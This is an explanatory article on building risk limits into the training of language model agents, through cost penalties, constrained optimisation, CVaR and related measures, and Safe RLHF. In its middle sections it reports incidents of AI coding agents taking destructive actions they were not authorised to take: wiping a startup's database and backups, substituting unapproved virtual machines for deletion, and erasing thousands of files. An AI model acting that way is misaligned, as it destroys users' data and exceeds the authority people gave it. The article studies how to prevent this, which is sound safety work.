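# Building risk objectives into the training of language model agents

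## What does it mean to build risk into an agent's training?

A language model agent is a language model that acts over several steps, usually by calling tools such as a file system, a web browser or a database, and sees the result of each action before choosing the next. Developers mostly train such agents to score as well as possible on average, then handle the danger separately with filters, monitors, permission rules and human approval. Researchers drawing on control theory and the mathematics of financial risk have asked whether some of that work belongs in the training objective instead. A developer would then include a limit on harm in the quantity that training optimises, alongside the score for completing the task.

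### Policies, runs, rewards and costs

*A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents* (Su, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as a loop. The model receives a request or an observation and produces an action, a tool carries out the action, and the tool's output goes back to the model as new information. A run (many papers say trajectory or rollout) is one complete attempt at a task, from the first instruction to the last action. The policy is the trained model, viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. Because the policy is probabilistic, the same instruction can lead to different runs. Risk is therefore a property of the full distribution of runs a policy can produce, and one successful run is weak evidence about it.

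Reward is the number that training raises, usually a score for task success or human preference. Cost is a separate number that records harm or rule-breaking in a run. Many developers never record a cost. But an agent that gives up on a task and one that wipes a customer database before failing may both earn a reward of zero, in which case they can only be distinguished by cost.

The formal version is short. Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, treat text generation as a sequence of decisions: the situation is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the reward arrives when the text is complete. A run $\tau$ has a return $R(\tau)$, the sum of its rewards with later ones discounted, and standard training looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest average return:

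$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\left[R(\tau)\right]$$

When a model only writes text, the current text and the token it picks fully determine the next situation. But an agent's tools can return different results for the same action, because a file may be missing or a backup may fail without an error message. The average in $J(\pi)$ then covers these unpredictable results as well as the model's own randomness.

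### How reinforcement learning changes a policy

In reinforcement learning, the policy attempts a task many times and a grader scores each run. The algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make the actions in better-than-expected runs more probable and the actions in worse-than-expected runs less probable. The cycle then repeats with the updated policy.

Two algorithms dominate reinforcement learning for language models. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which OpenAI researchers introduced in 2017, uses a second network to estimate how much reward a run will earn from each point onwards. It then makes actions more likely if they lead to more reward than estimated and less likely if they lead to less. PPO also clips its updates, so once an action's probability has moved a set proportion from its old value, moving it further in the same direction no longer improves the objective.

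Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024, keeps the clipping but drops the second network. It samples several answers or runs for the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each one's reward, usually divides by the group's standard deviation, and applies the result to every action in that run.

When no automatic test of success exists, developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Chaudhary and colleagues describe in three steps. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on good examples. People then compare pairs of its answers, and developers fit a reward model that predicts which answer people prefer. Finally, developers use reinforcement learning to increase the reward model's score minus a penalty for drifting from the fine-tuned model. This penalty keeps the policy close to the fine-tuned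 model whether or not that model is harmful, so it is not a safety term.

### Why a good average can include a disaster

Suppose a company asks an agent to free disk space on a server. One policy always makes a backup first, which is slow, so the agent sometimes runs out of steps before it has freed enough space. Another policy deletes files immediately. This is quick and almost always fine, but occasionally the agent deletes a folder that looks like temporary files and contains irreplaceable data.

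If the grader measures only the space freed and the time taken, immediate deletion scores highest, because the lost data never enters the reward. A developer can fix this by having the grader check for missing files and subtract a loss $L$. But training still optimizes the average reward, so if immediate deletion gains $s$ in reward on a typical run and destroys data with probability $p$, it scores higher than backing up whenever $pL < s$. A policy that causes frequent trivial damage also gets the same score as one that causes rare ruin if probability times loss is equal. GRPO adds another difficulty because, in any group of runs where no files happen to go missing, the immediate deletions score above the group's average and the update makes them more probable.

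The obvious reply is to make $L$ bigger. This will often work, because a large enough loss makes backing up the better policy. But somebody has to put a number on the loss of something irreplaceable before training starts. Scalar, Markovian rewards, which are single numbers that depend only on the present situation and action, are also limited in principle. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, found that such rewards cannot express most risk-sensitive tasks. If an operator's preference concerns the spread of outcomes, there may be no $L$ that reproduces it. The result concerns only what these rewards can express, so it doesn't establish how much the gap matters for any particular server.

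The scenario is plausible. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), which describes a coding agent, warns that an instruction as plain as "clean the folder" can hide a command that deletes everything inside it. TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* relays a developer's account of an agent, Claude Code, that wrote its own cleanup script and destroyed 48,218 files in 103 seconds. The script protected linked folders at the top level but missed the ones nested below. The developer admitted to having no proper backup. The account rests on a Reddit post that has since disappeared, so it is only a claim.

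### Four places to handle risk

A developer who wants to discourage the ruinous deletion can act in four places.

The simplest method is to put a fixed penalty in the reward. Training then maximises $\mathbb{E}[R(\tau) - w\,C(\tau)]$, where $C(\tau)$ measures the harm done in a run and the developer picks the weight $w$ in advance. OpenAI did something similar when training GPT-5.3-Codex, but with a bonus instead of a penalty. It had noticed that its Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered edits a user had made while they were working, so it trained the new model with a simulated user who made conflicting edits and rewarded the model for leaving them alone. A fixed weight doesn't limit the total harm, because enough reward can outweigh any amount of it. The developer can find out how much harm a given $w$ permits only by training the model and measuring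 the result.

With an explicit constraint, the developer instead sets the tolerable level of harm, a threshold $d$, and training maximises $\mathbb{E}[R(\tau)]$ subject to $\mathbb{E}[C(\tau)] \le d$. This is called a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), and the usual algorithms solve it by adjusting the weight on cost until the limit holds. The constraint still limits only the average cost. Chaudhary and colleagues object that good runs can then offset bad ones, so a policy may satisfy the constraint and still occasionally cause a catastrophe.

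Developers can address that objection by basing the training objective on the worst outcomes. The best-known version uses conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost of the worst fraction of runs. Under CVaR, the backup policy's score depends on its slowest jobs, and the other policy's score depends on the destroyed archive. Developers can minimise such a measure directly or set a limit on it, so the worst-outcome approach and the constraint often appear together.

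Outside checks do not change the model's weights. On the disk task, they might be a permission rule against deleting anything outside a temporary directory, a sandbox (an isolated environment that confines the agent's commands), or a prompt that asks a person for approval. They can stop the harm without changing what the policy attempts. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) repeats a point from earlier work that a blocked action is evidence of an intervention, not of an aligned model, and adds that safety assessments rarely measure attempted violations. Without that measurement, an agent that tries to delete the archive on every run and is blocked each time can look perfectly safe.

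The penalty, the constraint and the worst-outcome objective all count as explicit risk objectives, because each puts cost, or the spread of outcomes, into the quantity that training optimises. The fixed penalty barely qualifies. Outside checks do not count, even when they work well.

Ordinary refusal training does not count either. It rewards a model for declining harmful requests and scores each response separately. *SafeEvolve* (2026) contrasts this with the dangers that agents face over a whole run, such as harmful tool use or a privacy leak that never shows in the final answer. In the disk task, the request is legitimate, so the agent has no reason to refuse it, and the harm comes from deleting before backing up. Refusal training may well reduce harm, but it sets no limit on how much harm is acceptable across runs, and it usually combines harmlessness with everything else in a single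 preference score.

### Inside the model or around it

Su and colleagues want reward and risk optimised together. Rule filters and ad hoc checks, they argue, generalise poorly and give no guarantees, and an agent with memory and long plans needs security as "a native property" of its architecture. They do not propose to abolish outside safeguards, only to stop relying on them alone. Their design is the Reflective Risk-Aware Agent Architecture (R2A2), and its objective is a constraint of the kind above with one threshold for each sort of harm $k$, for instance privacy leakage or irreversible action:

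$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t C_k(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d_k \ \text{ for every } k$$

Here $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the situation and the action at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is the discount. At each step, a world model, which predicts the results of actions, estimates the future reward $Q_R$ and future cost $Q_C$ of every candidate action. The agent takes the action with the largest $Q_R + \lambda(d - Q_C)$. If that action's estimated cost exceeds the threshold $d$, the weight $\lambda$ rises before the next step; if the cost is below $d$, $\lambda$ falls, but never below zero. A constraint filter blocks any plan that still looks unsafe, and a reflection module checks past behaviour for contradictions and violations. On the disk task, immediate deletion would have a high $Q_C$, so as $\lambda$ grew,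 the backup would come to score higher.

R2A2 is a blueprint, and the survey reports no experiments with it. The survey claims that, under standard mathematical conditions, the mechanism converges to a policy that nearly satisfies the constraints. This helps little if the world model fails to predict that the folder holds the only copy, because the agent then computes a low cost and deletes it. It is also doubtful how far R2A2 is a training method, because the weight $\lambda$ changes while the agent is acting, and the constraint filter works like an outside check despite being part of the architecture. R2A2 is mainly a proposal to optimise reward and risk together, which is separate from putting risk into training.

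Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* for controlling risk from outside the model. They point out that post-training changes only the language model, while attackers can also target the agent's retrieval, planning and execution components. They are nearly as critical of guardrails that inspect each step separately, since risk can build up across steps that each look harmless. Their method sets one risk budget for the whole run and checks proposed actions against what remains. It is mathematically close to R2A2. Both approaches add up cost over a run and cap it, and they differ mainly in where they apply the cap.

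Real failures provide evidence for both camps. In April 2026, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms, in a single call to the cloud provider. Jacobs reports in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* that the founder blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. The provider's interface required no confirmation, the backups were on the same volume as the live data, and the agent's access token had broad permissions. All three problems could have been fixed without changing the model. But nobody had asked for the deletion. The agent was trying to fix a credential mismatch, and an agent that stopped to ask would have done no damage, even on the same servers.

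OpenAI had similarly mixed results with GPT-5.6, a model family it released in July 2026. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the company trained the models to avoid overwriting users' data without relying on extra cautionary prompts. It also describes a case from internal use in which a user authorised the deletion of three named virtual machines. The flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, could not find those names, so it substituted three other machines without asking and ran the cleanup on them. A rule limiting the user's approval to the three named machines would have prevented this, whereas a rule requiring only that the user had approved a deletion would not.

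Users then reported lost files. OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux said that the deletions most commonly occurred when users had granted full access and run the agent without a sandbox (quoted in Willison, 2026). The model would try to redefine the home directory as a temporary one and delete the real one by mistake. According to The Decoder, OpenAI responded by steering users towards safer permission modes and adding safeguards. But the model's own tendencies also change between versions. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that in its own tests GPT-6 Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions, including ones that cause data loss.

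Hardly anyone argues for relying only on training or only on outside checks. OpenAI combines trained behaviour with classifiers that can interrupt an answer and with monitoring across conversations. *SafeEvolve* goes further and updates the policy and its harness (the prompts, tools and rules around the model) in one loop, using the agent's own completed runs. People still disagree about how reliably training can make an agent back up the folder when no rule-writer foresaw the danger, and how reliably an outside check can recognise that danger in time when training has failed.

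## Which measure of risk can the training objective use?

A training algorithm can only raise or lower a number, so a developer who wants training to limit harm has to summarize everything a policy might do in one number. A risk measure does this by mapping the probability distribution of $C$, the total cost of a run, to a single value. Every risk measure ignores some features of the distribution, and training can make those features worse without any penalty.

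Assigning losses to the two policies from the disk-space task makes the differences concrete. Policy A, which backs up first, has a loss of 1 on every run, from storage and staff time. Policy B, which deletes immediately, has a loss of 0 in 99% of runs and 100 in the other 1%.

### Averages, violation rates and variance

Expected cost, $\mathbb{E}[C]$, is the measure in an ordinary CMDP. It is convenient because the expected cost of a run is the expected cost of the next step plus that of all later steps, so developers can estimate it with the tools they already use for reward, as Kim, Cho and colleagues note in *Spectral-Risk Safe Reinforcement Learning with Convergence Guarantees*. But A and B both have an expected cost of 1, so no limit on expected cost can admit A and exclude B.

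A developer could instead limit the probability of a violation, $P(C > c)$, where $c$ is the cost above which a run counts as a violation. With $c = 10$, A scores 0 and B scores 0.01. This measure is easy to explain to an outsider. It also fits the CMDP framework, because it is the average of a cost that equals 1 in violating runs and 0 in all others. However, it ignores how bad the violations are. If the lost folder had cost 100,000 instead of 100, B would still score 0.01. The result also depends heavily on $c$. At $c = 0.5$, every run of A counts as a violation, and B looks like the safe choice.

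A variance penalty, $\mathbb{E}[C] + w\,\mathrm{Var}(C)$, separates the two policies for any positive weight $w$, since A has a variance of 0 and B has a variance of 99. However, variance also counts costs below the mean as risk. Suppose an upgrade makes A's backup free in half of all runs. The mean cost falls to 0.5 and the variance rises to 0.25, so for any $w$ above 2 the score gets worse, even though no run costs more than before.

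Finance has used variance to measure risk for decades. *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 1999) shows that minimising variance, VaR or CVaR leads to the same portfolio if losses follow a normal distribution and the required return is a binding constraint, which helps explain why variance can work. The choice of measure matters much more when the distribution is lopsided. B's costs are far from normally distributed, with nearly all runs at zero and a few at 100.

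### From VaR to CVaR

Value at risk is the smallest cost that at most a fraction $\alpha$ of runs exceed:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(C) = \min\{z : P(C \le z) \ge 1-\alpha\}$$

At $\alpha = 0.05$, VaR is 1 for A and 0 for B. B's disasters occur in 1% of runs, within the 5% that VaR ignores, so a developer who minimised VaR would choose B, the dangerous policy. Requiring $\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(C) \le d$ is the same as requiring $P(C > d) \le \alpha$, so VaR, like the violation rate, ignores how far costs exceed the threshold. Acerbi (2001), in *Risk Aversion and Coherent Risk Measures*, compares it to an investor who worries about where the worst losses begin and neglects the losses themselves. VaR is also awkward to optimise. Rockafellar and Uryasev point out that VaR calculated from samples can have many local minima in which an optimiser gets stuck.

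Conditional value at risk averages over the tail instead of marking its edge:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha \mathrm{VaR}_u(C)\,du$$

A's CVaR is 1. For B at $\alpha = 0.05$, a fifth of the outcomes in the tail cost 100 and the rest cost nothing, so CVaR is 20. At $\alpha = 0.01$, the tail contains only disasters, so B's CVaR is 100. At $\alpha = 1$, the tail is the whole distribution, so CVaR is the expected cost. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) associate small values of $\alpha$ with uses such as medical advice and larger values with casual conversation, where heavy caution would make answers less helpful.

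"The average of the worst 5%" is ambiguous when many runs have the same cost, as an agent's runs usually do. One common definition averages the cost of all runs at or above VaR. B's VaR is 0 and no run costs less than 0, so this definition averages every run and gives 1. Averaging only the runs strictly above VaR gives 100. The integral includes just enough of the zero-cost runs to make up the worst 5%, and gives 20. Acerbi kept the name CVaR for the first definition and called the integral expected shortfall. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* later extended CVaR to discrete losses, and many authors now use the two names interchangeably.

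The integral is still a poor training objective, because it requires VaR, which moves whenever the policy changes. Rockafellar and Uryasev found a way round this:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \min_{t}\left\{\, t + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(C-t)_+\big] \right\}$$

Here $(C-t)_+$ is the amount by which the cost exceeds $t$, or zero if it does not. For B at $\alpha = 0.05$ and any $t$ from 0 to 100, the expression in braces is $t + 20 \times 0.01 \times (100 - t) = 20 + 0.8t$. This is smallest at B's VaR, $t = 0$, where it equals B's CVaR, 20.

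For a fixed $t$ this is an ordinary average over runs, so a developer can estimate it from $n$ sampled runs with costs $C_1, \dots, C_n$:

$$t + \frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(C_i - t)_+$$

Training can then adjust $t$ and the policy together. Rockafellar and Uryasev proved that minimising over both at once gives the same answer as minimising CVaR directly. If the loss is a convex function of the decision, any local minimum is also a global one. A language model's loss is not convex in its weights, so the formula gives a direction for improving the policy but doesn't guarantee that training will reach the best one. Liu and colleagues use the equivalent formula for rewards, with a small network that predicts $t$ for each prompt and risk level.

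Their objective takes CVaR separately for each prompt and then averages over prompts, so the tail consists of the worst runs on each prompt rather than the worst runs overall. They describe the earlier method of Chaudhary and colleagues in the same way. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 leads an agent to destroy data every time, at a cost of 100, while all the other prompts are harmless. The average of the per-prompt CVaRs is 0.1 at any $\alpha$, whereas pooling all the runs and taking CVaR at $\alpha = 0.001$ gives 100. A per-prompt objective therefore addresses rare bad runs within a prompt but gives no extra weight to a rare prompt that is always catastrophic.

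CVaR also needs costs that reflect severity. If a cost model only scores runs as 0 or 1, and a fraction $p$ of runs score 1, CVaR equals $p/\alpha$ until it reaches its maximum of 1. Any limit on CVaR below 1 is then equivalent to a limit on the violation rate.

### Coherence and its price

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a sensible measure should have, and they called measures with all four coherent. Applied to costs, a policy that is at least as costly in every outcome must have at least as much risk. Adding a fixed cost to every run must add that amount to the risk, and doubling every cost must double it. The final property, subadditivity, requires the risk of two combined costs to be no greater than the sum of their separate risks:

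$$\rho(X+Y) \le \rho(X) + \rho(Y)$$

The variance penalty fails the first requirement, as the upgraded backup showed. VaR fails subadditivity, so it can penalise diversification. Suppose an agent can store records worth 100 on one server or split them equally between two, and each server independently has a 4% chance of losing whatever it holds. With one server, the chance of a loss is below 5%, so VaR at $\alpha = 0.05$ is 0. With two, the chance that at least one fails is 7.84%, and VaR rises to 50. A developer who minimised VaR would therefore put everything on one server. CVaR correctly favours splitting the records, falling from 80 with one server to 51.6 with two.

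Subadditivity applies only to sums of existing costs. An agent with access to both a mailbox and a customer database can leak data in ways that neither permission allows alone, and neither $X$ nor $Y$ includes the cost of such a leak.

Shapiro and Li (2026), in *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization*, show that mixing an arbitrarily small amount of bad data into the distribution can move CVaR and a wide class of other coherent measures by any amount. VaR barely changes as long as the contaminated share stays below $\alpha$. In training, a faulty cost model could produce such data. If it wrongly scores one in 10,000 of A's runs at 1,000,000, A's CVaR at $\alpha = 0.05$ rises from 1 to about 2,000, while its VaR remains 1. Shapiro and Li acknowledge that some authors consider this sensitivity an advantage, because real catastrophes also look like outliers.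 A developer can cap the scores, but the measure then can't distinguish between harms above the cap.

CVaR has a limitation of its own, since it gives every run in the tail equal weight. Consider a policy that costs 20 in 5% of runs and nothing otherwise. Its mean is 1 and its CVaR at $\alpha = 0.05$ is 20, exactly the same as B's, although its worst run is five times less costly. Spectral risk measures can separate the two, because they let the weight vary along the distribution:

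$$\rho_\varphi(C) = \int_0^1 \varphi(u)\,\mathrm{VaR}_u(C)\,du$$

The weights $\varphi(u)$ are non-negative, add up to 1 and never increase as $u$ moves from the worst runs to the best. Constant weights give the expected cost, and weights of $1/\alpha$ for $u$ up to $\alpha$ and zero after that give CVaR. VaR would need all its weight in a spike at $\alpha$, with none on worse runs. Acerbi proved that a measure in this family is coherent exactly when its weights meet these three conditions. In his summary, a coherent measure "assigns bigger weights to worse cases". A mixture of half CVaR at 0.05 and half CVaR at 0.01 gives B a risk of 60 and the milder policy a risk of 20.

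The developer now has to choose a curve instead of one $\alpha$, and Acerbi thinks financial arguments alone cannot determine it, since it expresses a person's attitude to risk. The curve also complicates training. Kim and colleagues approximate it with a step function, which needs an extra threshold like $t$ for each step up. The error is at most proportional to one over the number of levels. They tested their method on continuous control tasks, not on language models.

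### Risk judged halfway through a run

All the measures so far assess the risk in a run's total cost before the run begins. But an agent learns more during the run, and a plan that minimised risk at the start may no longer do so. A planner is time-consistent if this cannot happen. *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures* (2011) describes an inconsistent decision maker as one who considers an option less risky than another today, but will consider it riskier tomorrow whatever happens in between.

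CVaR can produce this reversal. Suppose an agent opens a folder that is empty half the time, and an empty folder means the run has no cost. If the agent finds files, it can back them up at a cost of 15 or delete them immediately with a 1% chance of a cost of 100. Before the agent opens the folder, a plan to delete has a 0.5% chance of incurring the cost of 100. Its CVaR at $\alpha = 0.05$ is therefore 10, compared with 15 for a plan to back up, so deleting is the better plan. Once the agent has found files, the chance rises to 1% and the CVaR of deleting rises to 20, while the CVaR of backing up is still 15. Backing up is now the better choice, even though nothing unexpected has happened.

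The reversal comes from using 5% at both points. The worst 5% of all runs correspond to the worst 10% of the runs in which the agent finds files. At $\alpha = 0.10$, deletion again scores 10, so the original plan stands. Shapiro and Li make the more general point that time consistency depends on which measure the planner applies at later stages. For any policy that no alternative uniformly beats, they construct later-stage measures under which the policy is consistent. Their construction does not help an auditor who wants to apply one fixed standard at every step.

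Whole-run CVaR also makes the best next action depend on the damage so far, so Kim and colleagues add the accumulated cost to the description of the agent's situation. A language model agent has the history of the run in its context, which may serve the same purpose, but only if the damage is visible there. If a backup failed without an error message, for example, the context would not show it.

Nested measures remove the inconsistency by applying a risk measure at each step, working backwards from the end. If $c_k$ is the cost of step $k$ and $\rho_k$ is the measure applied there, given what the agent knows by then, the risk of the run is

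$$\rho_1\big(c_1 + \rho_2(c_2 + \cdots + \rho_T(c_T)\cdots)\big)$$

*Coherent Multiperiod Risk Measurement* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 2002) extended coherence to risks that unfold while new information arrives. *Process-Based Risk Measures and Risk-Averse Control of Discrete-Time Systems* (2014) proves that, under a mild condition on fixed costs, a measure is time-consistent exactly when it has this step-by-step structure. In the folder example, nested CVaR at 5% gives deletion a risk of 20 and the backup a risk of 15, both before and after the agent looks inside, so the agent plans to make the backup and has no reason to change that plan.

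However, nesting makes the threshold hard to interpret. The 20 in that example is a tail average of tail averages, and its severity compounds with each step. The average of the worst 5% of runs is only 10. Suppose an agent loses data worth 100 only if a backup fails (a 10% chance) and the folder then turns out to hold the only copy (another 10% chance). Total costs have the same distribution as B's, so whole-run CVaR is still 20, but nested CVaR is 100 because the bad outcome fills the whole 5% tail at each step. *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes nested measures as not law-invariant, which means that the risk depends on when bad news arrives as well as on how much of it there is. An agent that makes dozens of tool calls under a 5% nested measure could end up planning for something close to the worst case.

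No choice of one-step measures avoids this. Shapiro and Li report that, among coherent measures that depend only on the distribution of costs, only the expectation and the maximum break down into steps of the same kind. Nesting therefore can't exactly enforce a requirement that the average cost of the worst 5% of runs stay below $d$. Zhang and colleagues apply a nested measure to language models, token by token, but the risk in their training loss is drift from a reference model, not harm.

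*Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues, 2025) instead pools the steps from all runs, discounts later ones, and applies CVaR to the worst fraction of steps. For fixed thresholds, this becomes ordinary constrained reinforcement learning with altered rewards, which makes it practical. But, discounting aside, ten steps that each cause 10 units of harm count the same whether they happen in one run or ten. That seems a poor fit for agents whose harm builds up gradually. Whole-run CVaR accounts for accumulated harm, and its threshold is the easiest to state in words, so it is probably the better default when the developer can score complete runs.

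### Chance and ignorance

B's 1% failure rate describes chance, because even someone who knew everything about the servers as a group could not predict which run would fail. A developer may also not know the true rate. If B fails in 1% of runs in the training sandbox but in 3% on customers' servers, its CVaR at $\alpha = 0.05$ is 20 in training and 60 in use, so B meets a threshold of 25 in training but exceeds it in use. Sampling more runs in the same sandbox would not reveal this difference, because it would only make the estimate of the 1% rate more precise.

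Missing information can also affect the scores. If the cost model never checks whether a deleted folder had another copy, all of B's runs have a cost of 0, and CVaR is 0 at every $\alpha$. A standard CVaR objective accounts only for risks that appear in the sampled runs and their scores.

CVaR offers some protection against wrong probabilities. Ganguly notes in *Geometry-Aware, Adaptive Risk for Agents* that any coherent measure equals a worst-case average over a set of possible distributions. For CVaR, the set contains every distribution that multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most $1/\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.05$ the maximum multiplier is 20, so B's 1% failure rate can rise to 20%, which makes its average cost 20, the same as its CVaR. B's expected cost in deployment is therefore at most 20, provided that its failure rate there is no higher than 20% and the scores are right.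 But a kind of disaster that could never happen in the sandbox gets no weight, because its probability there is zero and stays zero when multiplied by 20.

Ganguly proposes sets of distributions that can also shift probability to outcomes near the sampled ones, with a penalty that depends on how far the probability moves. This requires defining a distance between outcomes, such as two server configurations. Acerbi mentions a cruder measure, outside the spectral family, that takes the worst result across several probability models. A developer could do this with CVaR by training against one simulator with a 1% failure rate and another with 3%, or by scoring each run with two cost models and keeping the higher cost. Neither precaution helps with a danger that all the models omit.

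More hedging is not always safer either. Ganguly reports that when several agents learn together, hedging against uncertainty about a partner can make cooperation less stable, because cooperating has a more variable payoff than defecting and a risk-averse objective penalises that variability.

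## How is a limit on risk enforced while a policy is optimised?

A threshold has no effect until the training algorithm responds to it. Researchers designed most of the relevant algorithms for the CMDP, whose limit applies to expected cost or, with costs of 0 and 1, to the violation rate. With $J_R(\pi)$ for a policy's expected reward and $J_C(\pi)$ for its expected cost, the problem is

$$\max_{\pi}\ J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

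PPO and GRPO raise a single number, so most methods build the constraint into that number through an adjustable price on cost.

### A price that adjusts itself

The price is the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, which is never negative. It joins reward and cost in one expression, the Lagrangian:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big)$$

If a policy $\pi$ breaks the limit, raising $\lambda$ lowers $L$ without bound. If it keeps the limit, $L$ is smallest at $\lambda = 0$, where it equals $J_R(\pi)$. Choosing the policy for which this smallest value is highest therefore gives the one that earns the most reward within the limit, which is the solution to the original problem.

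Training reverses the order. It first improves the policy with $\lambda$ fixed, which is ordinary reinforcement learning with reward $R - \lambda C$, and then changes $\lambda$. In theory, the reversal does not change the optimal value if the developer can choose from all possible policies, including random mixtures, and at least one of them has a cost strictly below the threshold. The second requirement is Slater's condition, which *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also uses to recast constrained reinforcement learning as a min-max problem. It is easy to satisfy, since an agent that refuses every risky task has a low cost. The first requirement is harder to satisfy. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) points out that the optimisation is no longer concave once the policy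 is a model with a fixed set of parameters, so practical algorithms alternate between approximate updates to the policy and to $\lambda$.

After each policy update, the algorithm measures the average cost $\hat{J}_C$ of recent runs and changes the multiplier. *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard rule, with step size $\eta$:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(\hat{J}_C - d)\big)$$

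Suppose a developer allows violations in 1% of runs, so $d = 0.01$, and starts with $\lambda = 1$ and $\eta = 10$. In the first batch 5% of runs contain a violation, so $\lambda$ rises by $10 \times 0.04$ to 1.4. A violating run now loses 1.4 units of reward instead of 1. In the second batch the rate is 2%, still too high, so $\lambda$ rises to 1.5. In the third batch the rate is 0.5%, so $\lambda$ falls to 1.45.

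With a small $d$, the multiplier can rise much faster than it falls. A batch with no violations lowers $\lambda$ by only 0.1, so it would take 15 such batches to fall from 1.45 to zero. After a bad start, the policy may therefore spend a long time being more cautious than the limit requires. The multiplier also lags, because it adds up past violations. The policy keeps breaking the limit until $\lambda$ is high enough to change its behaviour, and $\lambda$ keeps climbing until the policy is back within the limit. *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation* (2026) lists overshoot and oscillation as known faults of PPO-Lagrangian, the version of PPO that uses this rule, and mentions PID-Lagrangian as one remedy. A PID rule, borrowed from industrial controllers, responds to the current size of the violation and how quickly it is changing, as well as to the accumulated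 total.

Some oscillation occurs because no fixed $\lambda$ singles out the best policy that meets the limit. Suppose that on the disk-space task immediate deletion earns 0.02 more reward per run than backing up, but destroys data in 1% of runs, while the developer allows destruction in 0.5%. The best policy within that limit deletes immediately in half of its runs. However, deleting every time scores highest when $\lambda$ is below 2, backing up every time scores highest when it is above 2, and every mixture ties at exactly 2. Training can therefore swing between the extremes and keep the limit only on average over many updates. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, object that the guarantees for Lagrangian methods cover only such averages, and that nobody can usefully average the parameters of a large model.

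### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to language models. It replaced the single preference score of ordinary RLHF with a reward model trained on judgements of which answer is more helpful and a cost model trained on judgements of which is more harmful. The cost model is also trained on labels that mark each answer as safe or unsafe, so its score should be negative for safe answers and positive for unsafe ones.

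During training, the reward model and the cost model each score every finished answer. PPO estimates separately how much better or worse than expected the answer was on reward and on cost. It then subtracts $\lambda$ times the cost estimate from the reward estimate and divides the result by $1 + \lambda$ so that a large $\lambda$ doesn't make the updates larger. The update of $\lambda$ uses a moving average of the cost model's scores as $\hat{J}_C$.

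*BeaverTails* (2023), which introduced a related dataset, describes applying Safe RLHF to Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model. It compares rewards and costs before and after training, but this is a weak test because the scores come from the project's own static reward and cost models. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (Du, Kong and Srikant, 2025) gives a more informative comparison. It tests Beaver-v3, a model trained with Safe RLHF, against the paper's own method and several other newer ones. Beaver-v3 did best on the test set of PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of safety preferences, but the paper's method did better on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The scores again came from the Safe RLHF project's reward and cost models, which may have favoured Beaver-v3.

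Ideally, every answer would have a cost below the threshold. Du and colleagues explain that this is hard to achieve with a neural network, because it restricts every possible response, so most researchers limit the average cost instead. If costs can be negative, however, safe answers can offset harmful ones. When four answers in five score −1 and the fifth scores +4, the average is zero, so the policy meets a threshold of zero although a fifth of its answers are harmful. If every cost is either 0 or 1, a safe run scores 0 and can't offset a violation, so a threshold of 0.01 allows violations in at most 1% of runs. Some successors to Safe RLHF abandon the average. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two: HC-RLHF, which requires a high-confidence guarantee of safety, and RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of costs.

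The limit applies to the cost model's scores, not to harm itself. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) argues that a cost model fitted to pairwise comparisons underestimates rare, very high costs, so a policy can appear to stay within the limit when it exceeds it.

### Cheaper training and fixed penalties

Safe RLHF trains three models: the reward model, the cost model and the policy. Du and colleagues reduce this to two by building on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of answers without first fitting a reward model. DPO uses a formula for the best policy given a reward and a drift penalty, which lets it use the policy's probabilities in place of the reward.

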